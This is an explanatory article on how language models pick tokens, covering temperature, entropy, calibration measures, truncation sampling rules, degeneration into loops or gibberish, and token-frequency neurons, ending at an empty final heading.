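# Reading a language model's confidence from its output, and why some output turns to gibberish

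## How a language model turns scores into words

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and it builds an answer one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a procedure called the decoder picks one. The model computes these probabilities for every answer, right or wrong, but chatbot users normally see only the words.

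Users therefore judge the model's confidence from its words. They may well take a misplaced word, a broken sentence or a stretch of nonsense as a sign that the model was unsure at that point, and smooth prose as a sign that it was sure. There is some basis for this, since the model has often given an odd word a low probability. Whether the inference holds in general depends on the steps that turn the model's internal scores into text. It also depends on what "unsure" means, because people who work with these systems use "confidence" for at least four different things.

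### One step of generation

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describe generation as a loop. It starts from the context, i.e. all the text that the model has as input at that moment: the user's question, any instructions from the company that operates the chatbot, and the part of the answer that already exists. The network condenses this context into a vector h, a list of numbers that changes with every new context. Each token i in the vocabulary has a vector w_i and an offset b_i of its own, which stay fixed once training ends. The network combines them:

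z_i = w_i · h + b_i

The result, z_i, is the token's logit, or raw score. It is high when h and w_i are well aligned, so the same token can score high after one sentence and low after another. At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to any fixed total.

A function by the name of softmax converts them into probabilities:

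p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the shares add up to 100%. T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a comparison of models at several temperatures, describes T = 1 as leaving the learned probabilities unchanged.

The decoder then selects a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the context, the network computes a new h, and the process repeats. The decoder never compares whole sentences. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token continuation can take about 9.5 × 10^93 forms.

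Consider the context "The capital of Australia is". Suppose, for illustration, that only five tokens are in play, with the invented logits below.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 50.1% |
| Sydney | 4 | 11.9% | 25.6% | 30.4% |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 11.2% |
| the | 1 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 6.8% |
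| purple | −2 | below 0.001% | 0.06% | 1.5% |

To sample, the decoder lays the shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generates a pseudo-random number. At T = 1, "Canberra" covers the line from 0 to 0.696 and "Sydney" from 0.696 to 0.952. If the number is 0.75, the decoder writes "Sydney". About one draw in four gives "Sydney", which makes the sentence false but still good English. The nonsensical "purple" comes up about once in 1,600 draws. Raschka (2026) uses a German version of the example in slides on the watermarking of Claude's text, where 10,000 draws after "The capital of Germany is" would give "Berlin" most of the time.

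Once "Sydney" is in the context, the model predicts what follows "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A full stop can receive a high probability there, as it can after "Canberra", so the tokens after an error may look ordinary in both the text and the probabilities.

### What temperature changes

The effect of temperature is easiest to see in the ratio between two candidates, because the sum in the softmax formula cancels out:

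p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

"Canberra" scores one point higher than "Sydney", which makes it 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times at T = 2. It scores seven points higher than "purple", which makes it about 1,100 times as likely at T = 1 but 33 times at T = 2. Raising T from 1 to 2 makes "purple" roughly 24 times as likely as it was. The weakest candidates gain most in proportion, and a real vocabulary contains many thousands of them, so a high temperature can lead to gibberish.

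The ranking, however, is the same in all three columns. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so "Canberra" stays on top at any temperature. As T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the top token. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts this value usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has warned programmers that even then results will not be fully deterministic. Hydari and Iqbal attribute this kind of variation to numerical details and to the way servers process requests in batches.

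Temperature does not change the logits either. The University of New Mexico's teaching guide *The temperature parameter* (2026) states, "Temperature doesn't change what the model knows." It prints six answers from Qwen3 14B, an open model, about the origin of the Japanese name Kannon, two each at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4. The core of the etymology is accurate in all six. One of the two answers at 1.4 renders the Sanskrit name in the wrong script, while the other prints it correctly. Six answers are too few to test the claim, but in this example at least, a model that could produce the right letters still produced some garbled text.

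Some of the technical literature is less precise about this. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a higher temperature as making the model "less confident". This is true of the probabilities used in the draw, where the share of "Canberra" drops from 69.6% at T = 1 to 50.1% at T = 2, but the model's grasp of Australian geography is no weaker at the higher temperature.

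Temperature can still change how often a user receives a false answer. "Sydney" appears in 12% of draws at T = 0.5 and in 30% at T = 2. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but it reduces false answers only when the top candidate is right. If the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" were swapped, the model would output "Sydney" in 88% of draws at T = 0.5 and every time under greedy decoding.

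Training does change the logits, and it normally has two phases. In the first, developers train the network only to predict text, which produces a base model. A base model continues a document, so when given a question, it may answer or add more questions, depending on what kind of document the question resembles. In the second phase, called post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot using instructions, human preferences and tasks with rewards for success. Post-training changes the network's weights and therefore its probabilities, so findings about base models do not automatically apply to the chatbots that people use.

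### Entropy and log-probability

In the table the probabilities are concentrated at T = 0.5 and much more even at T = 2. Entropy expresses this spread as a single number:

H = − sum_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. The entropy of the five candidates is 0.55 bits at T = 0.5, 1.12 bits at T = 1 and 1.73 bits at T = 2. The maximum for five tokens is 2.32 bits, when each has 20%. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives the standard result that softmax gives the only probability distribution that maximizes the average logit plus T times the entropy (here with natural logarithms). Temperature therefore sets how much weight goes to spreading out the probability relative to favoring tokens with high scores.

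Entropy can also be high because several next words are acceptable. In another of Raschka's examples, "grey" and "overcast" are both likely after "The weather today is cold and", and neither would be a mistake. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input (an ambiguous question, or one with several valid answers), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more training data. Entropy over the next token mixes the two. In the Australian example, the split between "Canberra" and "Sydney" looks epistemic, since only one of them is the capital. The 1.3% on "the" may be aleatoric, since "the" could begin "the city of Canberra", which is also correct.

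Researchers and programming interfaces usually report a token's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 1 would have a log-probability of 0. At T = 1, "Canberra" has −0.36 and "purple" −7.36. Log-probabilities are used mainly for convenience, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes very small, whereas logarithms can simply be added. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.65. Longer answers have lower probabilities merely because they are longer, so researchers often correct for length by using the geometric mean per token, which is 0.87 here.

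Outsiders have limited access to these numbers and settings in some recent commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature and returns log-probabilities only when the programmer sets its reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning it writes before answering, to "none". Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Claude Haiku 5.5 can do the same. If a reply from one of these Claude models contains a strange sentence, a high temperature setting is probably not the cause.

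### Calibration and ranking

A model's probabilities are useful to a reader only if they match how often its answers are right, a property called calibration. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions, states 95% for each answer, and gets 60 of them right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this subtraction to answers with differing confidence. The evaluator sorts the N answers into bins B_m by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

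ECE = sum_m (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Perfect calibration gives 0. In the example every answer falls into one bin, and the ECE is 0.35.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and pure guessing gives 0.5. If the model states 95% for every answer, its confidence can't rank them, and the AUROC is 0.5. If it instead states 97% for the 60 right answers and 92% for the 40 wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in all 2,400 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 1, the maximum. The average confidence is still 95% and the accuracy still 60%. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, both groups fall between 90% and 100%, so the ECE remains 0.35. Taking "92%" at face value would mislead a user, since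 all of those answers are wrong, but a user who had learned to discard answers below 95% would keep only the right ones.

A weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. With the same numbers, bins narrow enough to separate 92% from 97% would raise it from 0.35 to 0.39, although no answer has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that papers rarely justify this choice.

The opposite failure is also possible. If the model stated 60% for each of the 100 answers, its ECE would be 0, but the numbers would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC next to ECE for this reason. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open chat models on four sets of questions and found a fair ranking but a poor scale, with an average AUROC of 0.70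 and an average ECE of 0.43 for the stated confidences.

Developers of most widely used models have not published such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none that reports calibration. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

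### Four meanings of "confidence"

The softmax formula gives the probability of a particular wording. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" make the same claim, but each has its own probability, which may be modest even if the model would name Canberra almost every time. That probability also depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang took answers that the models had already given and measured the probability of their tokens in different contexts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability, even though the answers, and therefore the number of correct ones, were the same.

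Users usually want to know the probability that an answer is right, but no step of the generation loop computes it. Logits score tokens as continuations of a text. Token probabilities come closest to the probability that the answer is right when each answer has only one possible wording, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe base models as reasonably well calibrated on tests of this sort, but add that post-training tends to damage calibration even when it improves accuracy. In free text, one claim can be worded in many ways, so token probabilities need further processing before they can be treated as the probability that the claim is correct.

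A model can also state its confidence as a number, as in "I am 95% sure", which researchers call verbalized confidence. The model produces this number by drawing tokens, as it does the rest of the reply, so "95" appears because it was a likely continuation. Such numbers are often too high, and only comparing them with graded answers can show whether they match the model's accuracy.

Finally, a reader can look at the tone of the prose, which may include words like "certainly" or "I believe", a refusal to answer, or an unqualified assertion. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class hedging and refusals as behavioral signals, and point out that users and downstream software see only the generated text, not the probabilities behind it.

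All four can differ within a single reply. Suppose the decoder draws "Sydney" at T = 1. The wording had a probability of 25.6%, and the claim is false. If asked how sure it is, the model might well write "90%". The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is grammatical and contains no hedge.

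## How temperature and unlikely tokens turn text into gibberish

At T = 2, "purple" in the Australian example comes up about once in 66 draws, which alone would look like an occasional slip. The output turns to gibberish because a real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that fit the sentence as badly as "purple" does, and because an answer takes hundreds of draws, each of which changes the context for the next.

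### Small probabilities that add up

At each step, most tokens in the vocabulary have a very small probability. These tokens form the tail of the distribution. Suppose one good token has a probability of 95% and 50,000 others share the remaining 5% equally. Each of the others has a probability of 0.0001%, so the good token is 950,000 times as likely as any one of them. But on average, one draw in 20 will still pick a token from the tail.

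Raising T to 2 reduces that ratio to its square root, about 975. Any single rival is still far behind, but 50,000 of them now outweigh the good token 51 to 1. The share of the tail at temperature T is

tail(T) = 50,000 × 0.000001^(1/T) / (0.95^(1/T) + 50,000 × 0.000001^(1/T))

It passes one half at about T = 1.27.

| Temperature | Share of the tail, all rivals equal | Share of the tail, sloping |
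|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 34% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 75% |
| 2 | 98% | 97% |

Real tails are not flat, so the table's last column spreads the same 5% along a downward slope. The second rival has half the probability of the first, the third has a third of the first's probability, and so on. This is closer to what Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* when they sorted language models' next-token scores on a range of tasks. Probabilities fell very steeply over the first few ranks and then slowly, roughly as a power of the rank. The slope makes little difference to the result. It matters more that a real tail also contains good words, so its share of the probability overstates the share of bad ones.

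Temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so greedy decoding would still pick the good token every time at T = 2, while sampling picks it about once in 52 draws. A model can therefore produce gibberish even though its top-ranked token is right at every step.

### From one odd token to a broken text

Let q be the probability that a single draw yields a token that doesn't fit. If q is the same at every step, a text of n tokens contains at least one such token with probability

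1 − (1 − q)^n

If the chance q of picking a bad token at each step is 2%, a text of 200 tokens has a 98% chance of containing at least one, and contains four on average. Cutting q to 0.1% lowers that chance to 18% for 200 tokens, but it is still 86% for 2,000 tokens. For 99 out of 100 texts of 200 tokens to have no bad tokens, q would have to be about 0.005%. A setting that looks harmless in one-line replies can therefore spoil a long essay.

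A text with four misplaced words in 200 would still make sense. But those words can do more damage through their effect on later tokens, because the decoder cannot take a token back and every later prediction depends on a context that contains it. After "Sydney", the usual continuations still fit. But "The capital of Australia is purple" resembles little in the training data, so the probabilities that follow are likely to be more spread out, which puts more weight on the tail and makes another odd draw more likely. If so, q rises as the text goes on, and the formula above underestimates the risk of odd tokens because it holds q constant.

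### What happened with GPT-2

The best-known demonstration is in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020). The researchers gave GPT-2 Large, a base model OpenAI released in 2019, the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens, using different decoding methods. Because the network stayed the same, the experiment cleanly separates the effect of the decoder from that of the model. GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, so the figures are dated.

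One of the methods was beam search, which keeps several partial texts in parallel (32, for instance) and extends the ones with the highest total probability. Given the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search produced text that named a Mexican university and then repeated the name over and over. Pure sampling, which draws from the unmodified probabilities at T = 1, produced cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and the quotation "Lunch, marge." Another pure sample contained the made-up word "umidauda", apparently a species of bird.

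Holtzman and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 10 means a geometric mean of 10%. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Average token probability | Texts stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 67% | 73.66% |
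| Beam search (16 texts) | 1.48 | 68% | 28.94% |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 10% | 0.66% |
| Human authors | 12.38 | 8% | 0.28% |
| Pure sampling, T = 1 | 22.73 | 4% | 0.22% |

GPT-2 assigned by far the highest token probabilities to the loops, lower ones to human writing, and the lowest to text from pure sampling, which was about half as probable per token as human writing. The researchers attribute this low probability to the mechanism described above, in which unlikely tokens enter the context and make it hard to get back to normal text. Bad text is therefore not a reliable sign of low confidence, since the model had low confidence in the cattle example but high confidence in the university one.

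When the researchers repeated a phrase such as "I don't know." in the context, its probability rose with each repetition. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. After a few repetitions, the most probable continuation is the same phrase again, so a decoder that always takes the most probable token stays in the loop.

### Why training leaves probability in the tail

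If GPT-2's probabilities had matched human writing exactly, sampling from them at T = 1 would have produced text that reads like human writing. It didn't, so the tail of unlikely tokens must have held too much probability. Part of the reason is the loss function, the penalty that training minimizes. At each position in the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.05 for a token given 95%, 4.6 for one given 1%, and 13.8 for one given a millionth. It would be infinite for a token given zero. Softmax cannot produce an exact zero, but probabilities close to zero also lead to large penalties when the token appears, so it is safer to leave a little probability on nearly every token. Eikema (2024) calls this kind of training "zero-avoiding" in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of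 the Mode*.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang built an account of truncation on this point in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022). They treat the learned distribution as a mixture of two others:

learned = λ × true + (1 − λ) × smoothing

The first part is the distribution of real language in that context. The second part, the smoothing, spreads a small amount of probability over the whole vocabulary, which prevents infinite loss. With λ = 0.95, one possible next word and even smoothing, this is almost exactly the worked example of the 95% token and the 50,000 others. Sampling goes wrong when it picks a token from the smoothing part, and removing the tail during decoding is an attempt to undo the smoothing.

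The mixture is a simplification, because a trained network does not store two separate distributions. Eikema suggests why the excess would fall on some words more than others. Nearly every context in the training data occurs only once, so the network has to learn from similar contexts together. If it encodes "He painted the old" and "He repaired the old" in much the same way, words that followed "repaired", such as "engine", gain some probability after "painted" too. Some of these groupings reflect real similarity in the language, while others may be accidents of training. Eikema left this hypothesis to be tested in later work, but it fits the finding that the tail is not uniform noise.

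### Rules for cutting off the tail

One remedy is truncation sampling, which removes the tail of unlikely tokens before the draw. Three rules are common. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Under all three rules, the decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

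Applied to the five candidates for the capital of Australia, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | Tokens kept at T = 1 | Tokens kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | Canberra, Sydney | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | Canberra, Sydney | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, the |

All of them remove "purple" but keep "Sydney". Under top-p at T = 1, the share of "Sydney" rises from 25.6% to 26.9%, because the decoder redistributes the probability of the discarded tokens among those that remain. Truncation removes nonsense but leaves plausible errors. For example, a passage that Holtzman and colleagues generated from GPT-2 with top-p sampling was in passable English but drifted from its subject, stranded whales, to petrels and "fowl".

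The differences between the rules become important at high temperatures. In the example with 50,000 equally likely rivals, raising the temperature to T = 2 cuts the good token's probability from 95% to 1.9%. Top-p with p = 0.9 then keeps about 45,000 rivals, and 98% of draws still go wrong. Top-k with k = 40 keeps 39 rivals, and about 4% of draws go wrong. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps none, since each rival has about a thousandth of the top probability. If the decoder truncates before applying the temperature, top-p also keeps only the good token, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that decoders often apply the temperature first.

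A fixed k has a different weakness, which was the original argument for top-p. The number of reasonable next words ranges from one or two to hundreds depending on the context, so a small k makes the text bland in some places and a large k lets in bad candidates in others. In a test that combined human ratings with the model's probabilities, where higher is better, top-p at 0.95 scored 0.97, only slightly above the 0.94 for top-k with a well-chosen k of 640. Pure sampling scored 0.67.

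Researchers disagree about whether min-p improves on the older rules. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues proposed it in *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) and reported better quality and diversity, particularly at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch re-examined the evidence the same year in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. They argued that the human evaluation had omitted data and used faulty statistical tests, and that min-p's lead on benchmarks disappeared once every method was tuned equally. The arithmetic above is compatible with both sides. Min-p holds up better at high temperatures, but a top-p user can choose a lower one. For this reason, Banayeeanzade and colleagues warn against comparing rules at a single temperature. When they tuned every rule, top-k scored slightly higher than min-p on diversity, but the margins of error were too wide to rank the two.

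### How far a better rule could go

Top-k, top-p and min-p all keep the tokens above some cutoff in the ranking and discard the rest. Even the best cutoff can separate good tokens from bad ones only if the good ones rank higher. To test whether they do, Banayeeanzade and colleagues took candidate tokens for a story-writing prompt from the top of the ranking down to about rank 80,000. They had the open model Qwen3.5-35B complete the text greedily after each one, and another language model judged whether the result was valid. Good and bad tokens were interleaved. As the cutoff moved down the ranking, the share of valid tokens among those kept dropped quickly, but valid tokens still appeared far down the list.

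These losses compound with length, as the risk of a bad token does. The paper proves that if many positions have such a mixed ranking, a rule that keeps almost all output valid must discard a constant fraction of the valid continuations at most of these positions. If each strict cutoff discards 20% of them, only about 1% of the valid texts remain reachable after 20 such positions. Across nine sizes of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, the overall trade-off improved only mildly with size. When 80% of the retained tokens had to be valid, the share of valid continuations that survived stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

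A better cutoff can still bring some improvement within these limits. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, a cutoff given only the number of valid tokens at each step achieved perfect validity and perfect diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, but the usual rules cut the list in the wrong place. On random numbers, the same cutoff did not achieve high validity and high diversity together. In open-ended writing, an idealized filter that allowed only valid tokens for the first two steps raised a measure of diversity from 0.33 for the best standard rule to 0.40, though the margins of error again overlapped. These results depend on a language model as judge and on searches only three tokens deep, so the size of the effect in ordinary long texts is uncertain.

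Truncation cannot produce variety without nonsense. A strict cutoff is enough to avoid gibberish, but it reduces variety. Current chatbots seem to lean towards less variety. For example, the paper reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The strictest cutoff, top-k with k = 1, is greedy decoding, which brings back the loops.

### Endless output at temperature 0

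Developers often recommend a temperature of 0 for factual work. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested this advice on 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered questions about sets of artificial documents that filled a context of 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. Roig ran each configuration eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and recorded how often an answer hit the maximum length before it was finished, which he takes as the sign of an endless generation.

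At 32,000 tokens, most models never or almost never failed this way at any temperature. The table lists the cases where these failures were most frequent.

| Model | Context (tokens) | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 128,000 | 5.07% | 4.02% | 2.21% | 0.33% |
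| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32,000 | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 128,000 | 2.96% | 1.22% | 0.42% | 0.37% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128,000 | 1.00% | 1.51% | 1.88% | 0.05% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 128,000 | 0.42% | 0.27% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

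The rate is highest at T = 0 in nine of the ten rows. Roig attributes this to the lack of randomness, because greedy decoding stays in a repetitive pattern if that pattern has the highest probability, while occasionally sampling an unlikely token breaks it. This explanation is consistent with the self-reinforcing phrases in GPT-2, although the study did not test the mechanism directly. Lack of knowledge can also start loops.

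Raising the temperature to avoid endless answers reduced accuracy only modestly. T = 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, but at 32,000 tokens accuracy at the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about two percentage points. Higher temperatures even led to fewer invented answers in 48 of the 90, though often by a small margin. The study has clear limits. Its author works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company, and it includes no proprietary models. Some of the answers that hit the length limit may have been long rather than endless. The highest temperature tested was 1, well below the level at which unlikely tokens take over in the examples above. Still, the results differ greatly from those of 2020, when GPT-2 looped within 200 tokens in 74% of passages under greedy decoding. Most of the models in this study gave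 hardly any endless answers until the context was very long.

### A threshold or a gradual change

Low temperatures favor loops and high temperatures favor gibberish. Several groups of physicists have looked for a phase transition in between, meaning an abrupt change in the behavior of a whole system as one parameter varies, as when water boils. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) measured how easily outputs generated at neighboring temperatures could be told apart. For Pythia 70M, a very small base model, the output changed fastest at about T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. These two points separate three regimes, which they call "frozen", "coherent" and "disordered". The result comes from a single prompt with outputs of ten tokens, which is too short to show a text turning to gibberish.

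A more extensive study puts the boundary at about T = 1. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) sampled 10,000 texts from Pythia 160M at each temperature and length, without truncating the token distribution. They replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly the word classes at two positions depend on each other as the distance between them grows. Below T = 1 the dependence never died out, because the texts repeated themselves. One, for example, repeated "The number of schools in the United States" again and again. Above T = 1 the dependence faded quickly, and the texts were strings of unrelated words. Close to T = 1 it declined slowly, following a power law, as it does in human writing. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-2-type models for five other languages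 showed the same pattern.

Part of this pattern appears even without a language model. Suppose a program ignores the context and draws each token according to its overall frequency in text. Suppose also that frequency is inversely proportional to rank, which is roughly true of English words, and that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. At T = 0.5, the most common token makes up 61% of the output, so the text is mostly "the the the". Its share falls to 9% at T = 1 and 0.2% at T = 2, while the share of tokens beyond rank 1,000 rises from 0.06% to 34% and then 86%. The output goes from repetition to a jumble of rare words without crossing any threshold, so a change from repetitive to incoherent text is weak evidence of a phase transition.

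The correlations are better evidence, since the program's draws are independent and would show no dependence at any distance. Nakaishi and colleagues also examined Pythia early in its training. After about 32 steps, its low-temperature output consisted of line breaks or "the the the", much like the program's, but the long-range dependence appeared only at around step 128. They also point out that Pythia's probabilities fit human text best at T = 1, close to the supposed critical point. This argument is less convincing, because training adjusts the probabilities at T = 1 to fit that text, so the best fit would be near 1 with or without a transition.

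The most recent test uses no neural network. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, constructed an artificial language of 16 symbols in which a tree of rules generates every text, somewhat as a topic branches into subtopics and then words. They calculated the exact probability of each next symbol and applied the temperature to these probabilities, so training errors could not affect the results. In texts of 1,024 symbols, the dependence between distant symbols followed a power law at every temperature they tried. As the temperature rose, the dependence became weaker and fell off faster with distance, but both changes were smooth, and neither of the two regimes from the Pythia study appeared.

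Kühn and Rosenow stress that this does not rule out a transition in real models, whose language is far richer than a fixed tree. But it does remove one argument for a transition, because a power law can arise from hierarchical structure alone and need not mean that a model is near a critical point. The proposed thresholds also differ. In addition to the values of 0.02, 0.5 and 1, an earlier analysis of GPT-2 found a threshold of about 0.1. The studies used different models, text lengths and measures, and may not have measured the same phenomenon.

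For a chatbot user, how long the text stays natural matters more than whether the change is sharp. Nakaishi and colleagues expect text to stay natural for some length before it turns repetitive or incomprehensible, and they expect this length to shrink as the temperature moves away from the critical value. They suggest that in modern models with large context windows, it may exceed the length of most practical tasks even at low temperatures, which would explain why some of these models rarely repeat themselves.

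## What a model predicts when it does not know what comes next

A high temperature flattens the probabilities after the network has computed its logits. The network can also produce flat probabilities before any temperature is applied, when the context gives few clues about the next token. Whether such a prediction leads to gibberish depends on which tokens share the probability. If all of them fit the sentence, the output is still good English.

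### The pull of word frequencies

Suppose a network has to predict a token without any context. Its average penalty in training is then

− sum_i f_i log p_i

where f_i is the share of token i in the training text and p_i is the probability the network gives it. The penalty is smallest when p_i equals f_i for every token. In a language with only two tokens, one of which makes up 90% of all text, the average penalty is 0.69 if the network gives each token 50%, 0.47 if it gives the common one 99%, and 0.33 if it gives the common one 90%. For this reason, *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) proposes the word-frequency distribution, i.e. how often each token occurs in text overall, as a starting point for training. This distribution is far from flat. In English, "the" is thousands of times as common as most words in a dictionary.

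Real predictions nearly always have some context. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, examined whether a model moves towards word frequencies when that context helps less. They used Pythia 410M, a small base model whose training text is public, so they could count its tokens. At 10,000 positions they measured the entropy of the prediction and its distance from the word frequencies, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

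D = sum_i f_i log(f_i / p_i)

D is 0 when the two distributions are identical. D tended to be smaller when entropy was higher, so less confident predictions were closer to the word frequencies.

Any kind of flattening would produce part of this correlation. Suppose word frequency is inversely proportional to rank, and a model gives 95% to one uncommon token and spreads the other 5% equally over 50,000 others. D is then about 9.0 bits. If the model instead gave every token the same probability, D would drop to 4.7 bits, even though a uniform distribution contains no information about word frequencies. Experiments that change one part of the network at a time provide better evidence.

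A model could store word frequencies in the offset b_i of the logit formula, because the offset is the same in every context. The evidence that models do this is mixed. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that fixed terms of this kind in BERT and GPT-2 significantly help the models' predictions match word frequencies. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* reports that models do not learn to use the offset this way on their own. More recently, *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) argues that language models both encode and temper a preference for frequent tokens.

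### Neurons that favor common or rare tokens

Stolfo and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the neurons of the network's final layer. A neuron computes one number from the context, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the hidden state. Some neurons in Pythia 410M raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. The researchers named them token-frequency neurons. In simplified form, such a neuron changes the logits to

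z_i' = z_i + a × log f_i

where a depends on the activation. A positive a favors common tokens and a negative a favors rare ones. Unlike temperature, this can change the ranking. Suppose that "the" is 10,000 times as common as "Canberra". With a = 0.5, "the" gains 4.6 points on "Canberra" in the Australian example, which is enough to overtake it.

To find token-frequency neurons, the researchers set each neuron's activation to its average value and recorded how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the calculation but held the part of the logits that follows word frequency at its original value. If the effect shrinks in the second run, the neuron works largely through word frequency. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, roughly 60% of the strongest token-frequency neurons' effect came through word frequency.

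When the activation of one neuron in Pythia 410M rises, the prediction becomes less confident and moves closer to the token frequencies. The neuron does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, although its role suggests it would do the reverse. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so moving towards the token frequencies can mean predicting fewer common tokens. The evidence for token-frequency neurons comes from three small base models, and for GPT-2 Small the researchers had to estimate the frequencies from a substitute for its unpublished training data.

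### Neurons that flatten the probabilities

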